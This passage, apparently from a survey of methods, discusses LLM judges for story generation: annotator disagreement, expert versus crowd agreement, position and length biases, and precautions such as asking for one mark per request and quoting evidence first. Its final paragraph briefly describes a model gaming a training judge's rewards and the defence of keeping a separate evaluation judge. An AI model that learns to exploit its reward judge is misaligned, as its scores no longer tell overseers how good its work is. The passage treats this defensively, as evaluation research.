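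People often disagree about a story for good reasons, so an LLM judge can't always agree with all of them. In one retelling, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks around the shop for something else he can afford. Two annotators gave this full marks for logic, and one explained that Evan might still have his everyday cash on him. The third gave it the lowest mark because someone without money can't afford anything.

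An LLM judge's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that both experts and online workers had marked. The same LLM judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the workers. The workers agreed fairly well with one another, so they weren't marking at random. But their marks hardly depended on which system had written a summary, and the experts' marks predicted the workers' marks no better than the judge's did.

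LLM judges' ratings of stories can match those of non-experts rather than experts, as they did in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues. HANNA's marks also came from online workers, so a judge that matches them might still be wrong by a writing teacher's standards.

Grammar is becoming less useful for ranking stories. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) found that three graduate students agreed strongly on how creative stories were but less on how fluent they were, because modern models rarely make grammatical mistakes. A judge that marked only grammar would give nearly all of today's models the same score. A judge's bias towards rich detail or elegant wording could still affect the ranking.

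### Making a judge more reliable

A judge that chooses between two stories can't give everything a five. But this doesn't remove a bias towards machine writing, since the judges that showed this bias with academic papers were also choosing between pairs. Judges may also favour a story because of its position, so researchers should show each pair in both orders. In the experiment by Nik Khah and Bahreini, further training made this position bias stronger overall when the question was about creativity. It also made the judges more likely to call the longer story more creative.

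Another simple precaution is to ask for each mark separately. Tutone and colleagues first had Llama give all eleven marks at once, but the marks were too similar across dimensions, so they switched to one request per mark. TinyStories did not take this precaution when it used GPT-4 to mark completions.

Quotations help if the judge has to find them before reaching a verdict, as the ConStory-Bench checker does. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, Llama also had to quote from each story, but the answer format put the mark before the quotation, so Llama could give a five and then look for a sentence to justify it. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment in which a judge had to map a story's causes and effects before marking it. The mapping improved the judge's correlation with human ratings by 3.6% to 16.6%,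 a modest gain if the correlation was initially low.

Experts can improve the criteria as well as check the marks. *Aligning Autoresearch* adjusted its written criteria until they favoured good human writing in a set of examples. With these criteria, the judge also preferred the human sections in papers it hadn't seen. This method assumes that the experts' version is better, which is reasonable for carefully selected papers but would need checking for stories from Reddit.

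When a judge's marks serve as rewards, a separate judge should assess the results. In Göttingen, Llama both gave the rewards and assessed the results. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* used two smaller judges for training and kept Gemini 3 Flash for the final evaluation, so that a model couldn't score well just by learning what the training judges rewarded. Different judges can still share a bias, such as one towards machine writing, so people also compared some of the stories without knowing where they came from, and their preferences agreed with Gemini's results.
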